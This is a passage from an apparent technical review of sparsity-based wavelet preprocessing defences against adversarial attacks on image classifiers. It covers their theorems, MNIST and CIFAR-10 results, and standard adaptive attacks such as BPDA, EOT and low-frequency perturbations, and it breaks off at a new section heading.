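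Texture breaks the assumption that the picture is smooth away from its edges. Grass, fur and gravel vary everywhere, so halving the width of the blocks gives four times as many blocks that contain detail, compared with twice as many for an edge. In the worst case, a texture's coefficients resemble independent Gaussian samples of equal variance. The largest 5% then hold only 28% of the energy, so a filter that keeps only those loses 72%. Regular textures need fewer coefficients if the basis suits them. For example, a striped shirt may need few cosine coefficients but many wavelet ones.

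### Small images have less to spare

Suppose a slanted edge runs from the top of an n by n image to the bottom. At every Haar level it crosses at least one block in each row of blocks, and each of those blocks has up to three non-zero coefficients. Over all levels, the edge produces about 3n non-zero coefficients out of n², or 3/n of the total. This is 0.3% for a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 1.3% at 224 by 224 pixels, and 9% at the 32 by 32 pixels of CIFAR-10. A single edge in a CIFAR-10 image can therefore have more non-zero coefficients than a filter that keeps 5% of coefficients would retain.

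MNIST digits are smaller still, at 28 by 28 pixels, but they contain little besides the pen stroke. Every block of blank paper has coefficients of exactly zero, and a blurred 3 still looks different from a blurred 7. That makes it plausible to keep only 1–5% of the coefficients, or roughly 8 to 39 per digit, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues do.

### A small error can still remove the answer

A filter can remove the detail that determines an image's label while adding very little squared error. In the four-pixel strip (9, 7, 3, 5), suppose the label is whether the first pixel is brighter than the second. This depends on a single coefficient, 1.41, which holds 1.2% of the energy. The filter deletes it and returns (8, 8, 4, 4), where the two pixels are equal.

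Photographs differ in how much fine detail a network needs to classify them. *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) ranks wavelet coefficients by their influence on a network's output and adds them back in that order until the network gives the right label. The network needed fine detail around the eyes to label a picture of a cat, but not to label one of a fox. A filter that ranks coefficients by size cannot distinguish these two cases.

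Discarding detail also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. In *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018) put several filters in front of Inception-v3, an image classifier, without retraining it. On 1,000 unattacked images, its accuracy was 95.6% with no filter. Soft thresholding of wavelet coefficients lowered this to 91.1%, which about doubled the number of errors. Accuracy was 90.1% with the finest wavelet level deleted, 88.3% with heavy JPEG compression and 85.5% with a filter that removed high Fourier frequencies. The filters that adapt to the picture or use localised patterns mostly did better, but the researchers tuned each filter for defence and didn't match them for the share of coefficients kept.

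Later networks show the same kind of loss. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large OpenCLIP model, trained to match pictures with captions, on distorted photographs and drawings in 16 broad classes. Shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it again cut accuracy from 78% to 75%, and blurring cut it to 72%. The loss would probably be larger on tasks that need finer detail than telling a bear from a bicycle. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) reports that removing the highest frequencies from the internal image features of vision-language models did the most harm to reading text and charts.

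### Detail that viewers don't miss

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that networks can classify images from faint detail. They trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures containing only high frequencies. The classifiers labelled more than 50% correctly, although people could barely see anything in the pictures until the researchers amplified the contrast. Classifiers trained and tested on only the low frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour, still scored above 30%.

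In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues repeated the high-frequency test on recent networks. They deleted everything below 32 cycles per image and trained a linear classifier on each network's output, using 16 filtered examples per class. Accuracy averaged over 11 datasets was 56.1% with DINOv3, which learned from images alone, and 36.7% with CLIP, which learned from captioned images. These are 65% and 49% of each network's accuracy on unfiltered images. If the images follow the 1/f law, the remaining frequencies hold a little over a quarter of the energy.

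People miss such detail because the optics of the eye blur fine patterns and later stages of vision weaken them further, especially in a brief glance. Wolff and colleagues found that their model's mistakes most resembled people's with a blur close to the measured loss of human contrast sensitivity for images shown for a fifth of a second.

A network receives exact pixel values, so it does not have this limitation. If a faint pattern helps to predict the label, training can give it a large weight, and Yin and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not discourage this. Attackers exploit these large weights on faint patterns.

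Networks don't always rely on fine detail. On images where texture decides the class, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that deleting the lowest frequencies raised the accuracy of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, but considerably lowered that of CLIP. It also found that lower-resolution images concentrate their information in the low frequencies, so a cut-off that suits one image size may not suit another.

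### Whether retraining recovers the loss

A normally trained network can fail on filtered images because the filter removed information it needs or because it never learned to use what remains. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) helps separate these causes by comparing two networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced to a small disc of low frequencies, roughly a tenth of the total. The normally trained network scored 18.6%, where guessing would give 10%, while a network trained with a penalty that made it rely on low frequencies scored 78.3%. Most of the normal network's failure therefore came from how it was trained rather than from lost information. On larger images with a milder filter, accuracy fell by about 7% for the normal network and 1% for the one with the penalty.

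Training with the filter in place still leaves a gap. Yin and colleagues trained networks on images filtered to keep only a square of low frequencies. Their results on unattacked images appear below, next to those for networks trained without the filters.

| Experiment | Filter | Trained with the filter? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Keeps the lowest 22% of frequencies | Yes | 96.3% | 92.4% |
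| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet | Keeps the lowest 4% of frequencies | Yes | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Shaham and colleagues, photographs | Soft thresholding | No | 95.6% | 91.1% |
| Shaham and colleagues, photographs | Deletes the finest wavelet level | No | 95.6% | 90.1% |
| Wolff and colleagues, distorted images | Shrinks to 64 × 64 and enlarges | No | 78% | 75% |

The ImageNet result is the most encouraging for a defender. The filter deleted 96% of the frequencies, which hold about a third of the energy by the 1/f law, and a network choosing among 1,000 classes lost 5.4 percentage points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the filter kept a share of the frequencies more than five times as large, but the network still lost 3.9 points, as the count of edge coefficients would suggest. The table doesn't include results for the same network and filter both with and without retraining, so it can't show exactly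 how much accuracy retraining recovers. Both retrained networks fell short of their unfiltered accuracy, which suggests that the filters removed some useful information.

### Choosing how much to keep

Keeping a smaller share of the coefficients removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image. This trade-off is easy to calculate for a perturbation with random signs, which adds an average energy of ε² to every coefficient. Take a grey photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with ε = 8/255, and suppose that keeping 500 coefficients changes a typical pixel by 0.05, or 13 brightness levels. The totals below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that the error falls as 1/M from there, where M is the number of coefficients kept, and that the filter picks the coefficients that are largest in the clean image.

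| Coefficients kept | Share | Squared error from lost detail | Perturbation energy let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 125 | 0.5 | 126 |
| 2,500 | 5% | 25 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 8,000 | 16% | 7.8 | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| 25,000 | 50% | 2.5 | 25 | 27 |
| 50,176 | 100% | 0 | 49 | 49 |

Keeping only 1% of the coefficients damages this picture more than the perturbation does. It is best to keep about 16%, or twice that at the ImageNet budget of 4/255. A defender who cares only about labels may be able to keep fewer, since the ImageNet network in Yin and colleagues' experiment tolerated the loss of a third of the energy. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation in the coefficients the defender keeps can get far more of it past the defence than the fourth column shows.

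The minimum falls where the smallest coefficient kept is about as large as ε, which matches the oracle rule from shrinkage theory. In a 2 by 2 Haar block, this means the left-right coefficient is worth keeping if the left and right halves differ in brightness by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image with a budget of 8/255, that threshold is 8 brightness levels, which ordinary shading and texture often exceed. For MNIST with a budget of 0.3, it is 77 levels, which the edge of a pen stroke easily exceeds but blank paper never does.

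## Keeping only the largest coefficients: what has been proved and measured

The simplest way to decide how much of an image to keep is to fix the number of coefficients in advance. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, did this in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018) with a filter they call a sparsifying front end. It keeps the K largest coefficients of each image, deletes the rest and transforms back. They proved limits on the damage that even an attacker who knows about the filter can do to a linear classifier behind it. Few preprocessing defences come with theorems, so the assumptions behind these ones are worth checking. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extended the work to neural networks, and Gopalakrishnan's doctoral thesis, *Signal Models for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), gives the fullest account.

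### What survives the filter

Suppose the clean image x is exactly K-sparse, and let S be its support, the set of K patterns with non-zero coefficients. With no attack, the filter returns x unchanged. An attacker who adds e changes every coefficient by ψ_k·e, inside S and outside it. If the K largest coefficients of the attacked image are still the ones in S, the filter deletes whatever e added outside S and keeps whatever it added inside. The output is

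$$\hat{x} = x + \sum_{k \in S} (\psi_k \cdot e)\,\psi_k = x + P(e)$$

where P(e) is the projection of e onto the kept patterns. The whole image gets through, along with the part of the perturbation that happens to lie in the same K patterns.

All the theorems start from this formula, which requires the support (the set of coefficients kept) to stay the same under attack. The filter is hard thresholding with a cut-off that varies from image to image, so a small change can bring a coefficient just below the cut-off into the support, and each coefficient that enters displaces another.

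### When the support cannot change

A budget of ε lets the attacker change the coefficient of ψ_k by at most ε‖ψ_k‖₁. Write λ for the smallest kept coefficient and M for the largest l1 norm in the basis. The attacker can lower a kept coefficient to λ − εM at worst, and can raise a coefficient that was zero to εM at most. The two cannot change places if λ − εM is greater than εM, which gives the condition of Marzi and colleagues:

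$$\frac{\lambda}{\varepsilon} > 2\max_k \|\psi_k\|_1$$

The condition is easier to meet with bases that have small, localised patterns. For a five-level Haar transform, M is 2⁵ = 32. With ε = 8/255, the smallest kept coefficient must exceed 2 × 32 × 8/255, or about 2.0. If the two halves of a block differ in average brightness by d, the coefficient that compares them is 2^(j−1)d at level j. The next table gives the contrast d needed at each level, again calculated directly.

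| Level | Largest possible coefficient, pixels from 0 to 1 | Contrast needed, in brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 2 | 256 |
| 3 | 4 | 128 |
| 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 |

No coefficient at level 1 or 2 can meet the condition, because the required contrast is greater than the difference between black and white. An image that meets it therefore has no detail at those levels and is a mosaic of flat squares at least four pixels wide. Stopping the transform at level 2 would lower the requirement to 0.25, but a 224 by 224 image would then have 3,136 block averages. These are 6.25% of its coefficients, so a filter that keeps 5% couldn't keep them all. A cosine transform of the whole image raises the requirement to 14, because its flat pattern has an l1 norm of 224.

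Real photographs aren't exactly sparse, which makes it even harder to guarantee that the filter keeps the same coefficients after a perturbation. If the deleted coefficients are not zero, the gap between the smallest kept coefficient and the largest deleted one has to exceed 2εM. In the illustrative photograph used earlier to choose how much to keep, the k-th largest coefficient is 250/k, so only 124 coefficients are above 2.0. If a filter keeps 2,500 of them, the smallest kept coefficient is 0.1 and the next coefficient is only 0.00004 smaller. Almost any perturbation will change which coefficients near the cut-off are kept. One such swap hardly alters the picture, but the formula for the output and the theorems built on it no longer apply exactly.

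The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The four-pixel strip (9, 7, 3, 5) fails it when ε = 1 and M = 2, because the smallest kept coefficient is exactly 4 and would have to exceed 4. The deleted coefficients are 1.41 and −1.41. Yet no attacker within the budget can change the support. The closest attempt, (1, −1, 1, 1), raises the first small coefficient to 2.83 but lowers the kept one only to 3. Both coefficients depend on the same pixels, so the attacker cannot raise one and lower the other as far as possible at the same time. The general condition ignores this, and it also treats every pattern as if it were as wide as the widest.

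### How far the score can move

Suppose the support does stay the same. A linear classifier's score then moves by w·P(e), and because a projection is symmetric this equals e·P(w). The attacker is in effect facing an unfiltered classifier with weights P(w), the part of w that lies in the kept patterns. The earlier argument about matching signs applies unchanged, so an adaptive attacker's best perturbation is ε sgn(P(w)), and it moves the score by

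$$\varepsilon\,\|P(w)\|_1$$

An unaware attacker still uses ε sgn(w), which moves the score by ε|sgn(w)·P(w)|. On the four-pixel strip, P(w) is (0.5, 0.5, −1, −1), and the two formulas give the movements found earlier, 3 for the adaptive attacker and 0 for the unaware one.

To say something general, Marzi and colleagues average over classifiers. They assume that the weights are independent random numbers with a mean and median of zero and an average size of μ. With no filter the damage is ε‖w‖₁, or about εμN. For the unaware attacker behind the filter, the damage is the absolute value of

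$$\varepsilon\sum_{k \in S} (\psi_k \cdot w)(\psi_k \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(w))$$

Each term of the sum has an expected value of μ, because products of one weight with the sign of another average to zero, a weight times its own sign is its absolute value, and the squared entries of ψ_k add up to one. The K terms add up to about εμK, so the filter reduces the unaware attacker's damage to a fraction K/N of its original size. This estimate becomes exact only as K grows. With Gaussian weights and K = 15, the value used in some of the digit experiments, the damage could typically be about 40% above or below the prediction.

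The adaptive attacker gets a weaker theorem. Adding up the patterns one by one gives

$$\varepsilon\|P(w)\|_1 \le \varepsilon\sum_{k \in S} |\psi_k \cdot w|\,\|\psi_k\|_1$$

with equality when the kept patterns don't overlap. If the l1 norms grow no faster than log N, the right-hand side is at most K times some power of log N, with probability tending to one. The filter therefore reduces the damage to a fraction of order K polylog(N)/N, where polylog(N) stands for that power. The published proof treats ψ_k·w as a Gaussian variable, but this isn't needed. Since ψ_k·w is never more than ‖ψ_k‖₁ times the largest weight, and the theorem already assumes bounded weights, each term is of order (log N)² at most, whether or not the weights are random.

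Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' abstract summarises both results as a reduction by "a factor of roughly K/N". This is fair for the unaware attacker but overstates the reduction for the adaptive one. For an MNIST digit, N is 784 and (log N)² is 44.4, so keeping 2% of the coefficients makes (K/N)(log N)² equal to 0.02 × 44.4 = 0.89. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, but if they were all one, it would guarantee almost no reduction for an image this size.

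A more useful figure comes from the fact that the l1 norm of P(w) is at most √N times its Euclidean length. For random weights with standard deviation σ, that length is about σ√K. With Gaussian weights, the adaptive attacker can therefore do at most about 1.25√(K/N) of the original damage, in any orthonormal basis. That is 18% when the filter keeps 2% of the coefficients and 28% when it keeps 5%. So random weights guarantee a reduction even against an attacker who knows the filter, but a much smaller one than K/N suggests.

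### Wide patterns

How much the adaptive attacker gains over the unaware one depends on the width of the kept patterns. A Haar pattern at level j has an l1 norm of 2^j, so each one that the filter keeps gives the adaptive attacker 2^j times as much as it gives the unaware one. Suppose the filter keeps 49 coefficients of a 224 by 224 image, all with the same orientation and from a single level, so that the patterns don't overlap. With Gaussian weights, the attackers retain these shares of the damage they could do without the filter:

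| Level of the 49 kept coefficients | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The assumption that l1 norms grow like log N excludes the coarse levels, because a pattern that covers a fixed share of the image has an l1 norm proportional to √N. The level-5 pattern spans a seventh of the image's width and has a norm of 32. In a 1,024 by 1,024 image, a pattern spanning the same fraction of the width would have a norm of about 146, while log N would rise only from 10.8 to 13.9.

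In photographs, the typical coefficient doubles in size with each coarser level, so a filter that keeps only the largest coefficients tends to keep wide patterns. An adaptive attacker can do the most harm through these patterns.

### Trained weights

Random weights are spread evenly over all N patterns, so a filter that keeps K of them removes most of w. But classifiers in use have trained weights, and training tends to put weight where the images have content. For example, the weights w = (1, 1, −1, −1) on the four-pixel strip lie wholly in the second Haar pattern, so P(w) = w. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move this classifier's score by 4 with or without the filter, and doesn't need to know that the filter is there.

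The bound on the adaptive attacker's damage still holds in such a case, but the comparison with the undefended classifier changes, because that classifier was never exposed to damage of order N.

In the experiments, retraining the classifier on filtered images pushes it somewhat in this direction. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, whose weight vector w is a weighted sum of training images. If those images all shared one support, w would lie inside it and the filter would give no protection beyond what retraining had already given. Digits have different supports, so part of w should fall outside the support of any one digit, but the theorems don't give the size of that part.

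### From a linear classifier to a network

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues carry the argument over to networks whose switches are ReLU units, which pass a positive input through and replace a negative one with zero. For a given setting of the switches the output is w_x·x − b_x, with weights and a constant that depend on the image. The change caused by a perturbation then splits in two:

$$w_{x+e}\cdot e \;+\; \left[(w_{x+e} - w_x)\cdot x - (b_{x+e} - b_x)\right]$$

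The linear theory covers only the term outside the brackets. It gives no bound on the size of the bracketed part, which comes from switches that flip.

Their third theorem is meant to show that few switches flip when an attack proceeds in small steps. It models each unit's weights as random and requires the step size to be at most |b|/‖w‖₁ − C, where w and b are now the weights and bias of one unit and C is a positive constant. However small the steps are, |b| must therefore exceed C‖w‖₁, and since ‖w‖₁ grows in proportion to N, the bias must grow too. But the theorem also scales every image to unit length, so w·x stays at about the size of a single weight. The bias alone then decides whether the unit is on or off, which makes the network effectively linear.

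Gopalakrishnan measured a four-layer MNIST network and found that, on average, only a small share of switches flipped in each attack step of 0.01. The flips can still add up over a full attack, and an attacker can flip many at once by starting from a random point within the perturbation budget, as PGD does.

The same model can be used to design an attack. For each wrong class, the attacker uses the difference between that class's local weights and the true class's to calculate how far a perturbation could shift the scores towards the wrong class. The attacker then applies the largest allowed perturbation towards the most vulnerable class. This is the same as the fast gradient sign method when there are two classes, but is stronger with ten. It reduces the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 28.43%, compared with 42.01% for the fast gradient sign method.

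### Results on handwritten digits

For the linear case, the researchers trained a support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s. The filter kept 15 of the 784 coefficients (2%), and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without an attack, the unfiltered classifier labelled 98.64% of the digits correctly.

| Attack on the 3-versus-7 classifier | No filter | Sparsifying front end |
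|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 0.25% | 98.37% |
| Adaptive | 0.25% | 95.37% |

This is a large effect against an attack that otherwise defeats the classifier, and most of it remains when the attacker knows the filter. The original experiments of Marzi and colleagues gave similar figures at a slightly larger budget, 97.31% and 94.62%. In those experiments, the filter also slightly raised accuracy on unattacked digits, from 98.20% to 98.59%. They used a wavelet whose patterns aren't orthogonal, so the theorems don't cover them, but the later experiments used orthogonal patterns. Neither comparison separates the effect of the filter from that of the retraining that comes with it.

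The adaptive attack in these tests was a single step that assumed the support would not change. When the filter kept a larger share of the coefficients, this attack did less damage than the unaware one, because the support changed and the attack was aimed at the "wrong subspace". An attacker who knows the filter can still use the unaware attack, so this result showed that the adaptive attack needed improving, and recomputing the support as the perturbation grows did improve it. The researchers consider this case unimportant in practice because filters that keep so many coefficients give little protection.

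The ten-class experiment used a four-layer network, a budget of 0.2 and a filter that kept 3.5% of the coefficients, or 27 per digit. All the attacks on the filtered network accounted for the filter.

| Attack on the ten-class network | No filter | Sparsifying front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 98.97% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear attack, one step | 28.43% | 78.27% |
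| Locally linear attack, many steps | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| Fast gradient sign method, many steps | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| The same with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD with 100 random restarts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The filter lowers accuracy on clean digits by a third of a percentage point and raises it from 5% to 61% under the strongest attack. Here too, the gain includes the effect of retraining.

PGD needs a gradient for the filter, and the researchers tried three. Treating the filter as returning its input unchanged left 64.62% of the digits correctly labelled. Using the projection onto the K largest coefficients left 65.48%, and repeatedly updating that projection within each step left 61.04%. They report the result for the version that did the most damage overall. Counting a digit as lost if any of the three attacks fooled the network would give an equal or lower figure.

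The effect of restarts is a reason for caution about the 61%. Lengthening the many-step fast gradient sign attack from 100 steps to 1,000 only changed the accuracy from 75.13% to 74.97%, so adding more steps would apparently have helped little. Yet PGD with the same simple gradient and 100 starting points lowered the accuracy to 64.62%. Without the filter, restarts made hardly any difference. Because the result with the filter depends so much on the starting point, the attack may be missing perturbations that a better search would find.

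An earlier version of the experiment shows how much the choice of attack can matter. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) reported 84.04% for a similar network and filter against the one-step locally linear attack at a budget of 0.25. The later figure is 23 points lower even though the budget is smaller.

Gopalakrishnan also ran an attack that limits the total squared change but not the change to any single pixel. It cut the filtered network's accuracy to 0.92%. This doesn't contradict the 61%, because 94.18% of the attacked images had at least one pixel that changed by more than the budget of 0.2.

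### Whether an unchanged support explains the protection

If the theory holds on MNIST, the filter should work when the attack leaves the support unchanged and fail otherwise. In the thesis, Gopalakrishnan counted how many of the same coefficients were kept before and after the attack. The overlap was high for most digits, and Gopalakrishnan takes this to mean that the support condition approximately holds.

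But the overlaps looked almost identical for digits where the defence worked and digits where it failed. The thesis shows one digit that the linear classifier got wrong although the same 15 coefficients were kept, and another that it got right although only 9 of the 15 were the same. Keeping the same coefficients evidently doesn't ensure the right label, because the attacker can still change their values enough to cause an error on some digits.

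### Comparison with adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues developed a form of adversarial training that perturbs the training images with PGD and trains the network to label the results correctly. It needs no filter. Gopalakrishnan applied it to the same four-layer architecture and attacked both defences with PGD, using 100 steps and 100 restarts.

| Budget ε on MNIST | Front end, under attack | Front end, clean | Adversarial training, under attack | Adversarial training, clean |
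|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92.18% | 98.97% | 95.83% | 99.54% |
| 0.2 | 61.04% | 98.97% | 92.95% | 99.20% |
| 0.3 | 13.15% | 98.97% | 90.57% | 99.15% |

The front end is competitive with adversarial training only at the smallest perturbation budget. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, it has little effect, and adversarial training is also more accurate on clean digits. The front end does save computing time, because it adds only a wavelet transform, whereas adversarial training with an attack of M steps takes roughly M times as long as ordinary training.

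Gopalakrishnan attributes the collapse at 0.3 to the fact that the theory covers only relatively small perturbations. Under the support condition, the smallest kept coefficient of a two-level Haar transform would have to exceed 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4 at the three budgets. No coefficient other than a block average can exceed 2, so at 0.3 the condition protects no detail. These figures are only a rough guide, because the experiments used a smoother wavelet, for which the exact numbers would differ.

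The proofs behind the papers' description of the front end as "provably effective" concern the average movement of the score over random linear classifiers. They don't establish that any particular digit is safe. Some other defences do come with proofs for individual digits. The thesis lists a network, trained by a method of Wong and colleagues, that provably keeps the correct label on 96.33% of the test digits under any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.1. That guaranteed figure is higher than the 92.18% that the front end reached against one particular attack.

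### Colour photographs

The thesis also includes one experiment on CIFAR-10, with a 32-layer network and a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The filter separates brightness from colour, then keeps 3.5% of the brightness coefficients (about 36 for a 32 by 32 image) and 1% of those in each of the two colour channels (about 10). A single slanted edge can produce more coefficients than the filter keeps.

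| Defence on CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.11% | 11.32% |
| Sparsifying front end | 62.30% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 88.63% | 66.82% |

The front end makes the network harder to attack but lowers its clean accuracy by almost 29 points. The adversarially trained network labels more images correctly under attack than the filtered network does with no attack.

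All these measurements come from the group that designed the filter. No other researchers seem to have published a re-evaluation or tested the 61% on MNIST and the 40% on CIFAR-10 with newer attacks. According to the thesis, sparse projections are not enough against large perturbations, and the fixed wavelet basis is only a first guess. The group's next filter, described in *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs* (Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2020), uses patterns learned from the data and rounds the coefficients to a few values. The aim is for clean coefficients to lie far enough from the rounding boundaries that rounding removes a small perturbation completely.

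## How an attacker who knows the transform gets past it

An attacker who knows a filter's basis and how many coefficients it keeps can work out how each pixel change affects the classifier's answer, and use this to choose the changes. Practical obstacles remain, such as a filter that has no useful gradient or one that makes random choices, but attackers have methods for both.

### One function with one gradient

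A filter g followed by a classifier with loss L is a single function, L(g(x)). The chain rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)^T\, \nabla L(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker multiplies the classifier's gradient, computed on the filtered image, by the filter's Jacobian J_g(x), which lists how much each output pixel changes per unit change in each input pixel. Athalye and colleagues note that if the filter is smooth, following this combined gradient is often enough to defeat it.

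If the filter keeps the same patterns for every image, its Jacobian is the projection P onto those patterns. The gradient with respect to the input image is then P(∇L), and the strongest single step is ε sgn(P(∇L)). This step is the earlier adaptive attack on a linear classifier, with ∇L in place of the weights w. For a deep network, the attacker repeats the step with PGD.

An attacker can handle thresholding nearly as easily. With a fixed threshold, small changes to kept coefficients pass through in full, so the filter's Jacobian is the projection onto the patterns it currently keeps.

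But this gradient has no component along the patterns that the filter currently deletes. On a flat grey image, where every thresholded coefficient is zero, it has components only along the block averages. An attacker could still push a coarse coefficient over the threshold, as the striped Haar pattern did earlier, but the exact gradient doesn't include that coefficient's effect until it crosses.

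### Replacing the gradient of a step

Rounding is harder for a gradient-based attack to get past, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a filter rounds a coefficient to the nearest 10, and the classifier's score is the rounded value minus 25, with a positive score giving the wrong label. A clean coefficient of 23 becomes 20 and scores −5. Raising the coefficient to 24 leaves the score at −5, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

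Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, is the remedy that Athalye and colleagues introduced. The attacker runs the real filter forwards but uses the slope of a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla L(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the example, the attacker keeps raising the coefficient even though the score stays at −5. When the coefficient reaches 26, the filter rounds it up to 30 and the score jumps to 5. The filter has turned the attacker's change of 3 into a change of 10 in the classifier's input.

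The identity works as a stand-in for the preprocessor because the preprocessor returns nearly its input. Rounding to the nearest ten, for example, is flat between jumps, but when the input rises by 100, so does the output, so the average slope is 1. Individual attack steps are slightly wrong, and Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps as a result. They also found that the attacker should use the stand-in only for the gradient. Using it in the forward pass too made some attacks many times less effective and others completely ineffective, presumably because the attacker was then optimising against a different system.

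The identity is a poor stand-in for a filter that deletes most coefficients. For a linear classifier it gives the gradient w, as if there were no filter, and so produces the unaware attack. On the four-pixel strip, that attack is the perturbation (1, −1, 1, −1), which the filter removes completely. A better stand-in follows the filter's shape, such as a smooth curve that is nearly flat well below the threshold and has a slope near 1 above it. Trying several stand-ins is sensible.

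Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose designers had claimed security against informed attackers. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. They also list signs that an attack is failing because it lacks a good gradient. For example, a one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation may still leave some images correctly labelled.

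### Averaging over a random filter

A defender can choose the filter at random for each image, perhaps by shifting the grid of wavelet blocks. An attacker who knows the possible choices but not the one that will come up can maximise the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker draws m random filters t₁ to t_m at each step and uses

$$\nabla_x\, E_t[L(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(t_i(x))$$

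This is expectation over transformation, or EOT. If the random filter also rounds or thresholds, the attacker can compute each term with BPDA.

In this example, the strip classifier has weights (2, −1, 1, −3) and a filter replaces pairs of pixels with their average. Half the time it pairs the first pixel with the second and the third with the fourth. Otherwise it pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the first. The two gradients are (0.5, 0.5, −1, −1) and (−0.5, 0, 0, −0.5), and their average is (0, 0.25, −0.5, −0.75). An attacker with a budget of 1 raises the second pixel, lowers the last two and moves the score by 1.5 on average. An attacker who knew each draw in advance could move it by 3 or by 1, an average of 2. The randomness therefore removes a quarter of the damage here, because the two gradients have opposite signs at the first pixel and cancel when averaged.

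### Building the perturbation from patterns the filter keeps

Shaham and colleagues derived an attack that changes only the coefficients the filter keeps. Put the kept patterns in the columns of a matrix D_r and the deleted ones in D_f, so that the image is

$$x = D_r z_r + D_f z_f$$

where z_r and z_f are the two sets of coefficients. The attacker wants to change z_r alone. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to z_r is D_rᵀ∇L(x), and multiplying by D_r turns this back into an image:

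$$D_r D_r^T\, \nabla L(x) = P(\nabla L(x))$$

This is the classifier's ordinary gradient after it has passed through the defender's filter. Shaham and colleagues call it the filtered gradient attack. They extend it to any denoiser by applying the denoiser to the gradient, then taking a step of size ε along the signs of the result. The attack takes the gradient at the original image, whereas the chain-rule attack on a projection takes it at the filtered image. If the filter keeps only the slowest waves, this is a low-frequency attack. Their tests used only a single step.

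Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that taking signs can push part of the perturbation out of the kept set. The signs of a slow cosine wave form a square wave, and about 19% of its energy lies in faster waves that the filter may delete. The attacker still gains from taking signs, because the slow part of the square wave has a height of 4ε/π, or 1.27ε, while a pure cosine within the budget can have a height of at most ε.

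### How few slow waves are enough

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, measured how far an attacker can shrink the set of patterns. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with a gradient method that minimises the squared error needed to change the label. They restricted the perturbation to the slowest cosine waves in each colour channel. The last column below converts their squared errors into the change in a typical pixel.

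| Share of cosine waves allowed | Numbers the attacker can vary | Success rate | Typical pixel change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1.6% | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 0.4% | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

The attack still succeeded every time when it used only 1.6% of the waves, but it needed pixel changes about 1.6 times as large. A filter that keeps only those waves would let the whole perturbation through. The experiment had no such filter, so it doesn't show how a network would respond to the perturbation on a blurred photograph. It also limited the total squared error rather than the change to each pixel.

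The success might have come from the smaller search space rather than from low frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated the two explanations by restricting an l-infinity attack to equally large sets of low, middle, high or randomly chosen cosine waves. Their targets included the preprocessors from the four best defences in a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a mixture of shifts and rotations, and median smoothing. The original defences put these in front of groups of networks, but the researchers put each one in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet network. The budget was 16/255, or 32/255 when the attacker had to produce a specified wrong label.

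The low-frequency version did best of the four restricted attacks. It also beat the unrestricted attack by wide margins when the network had a preprocessor, even though the attacker had computed the perturbations without it. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often against a network protected by the trained denoiser that won the competition as against the same network with no denoiser.

Restricting the attack to low frequencies made it weaker against an undefended network. Sharma and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and preprocessing had mainly reduced vulnerability to perturbations outside the low frequencies. A filter that keeps a photograph's largest wavelet coefficients is probably vulnerable to the same attack, since most of those coefficients belong to broad patterns.

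### Changing which coefficients survive

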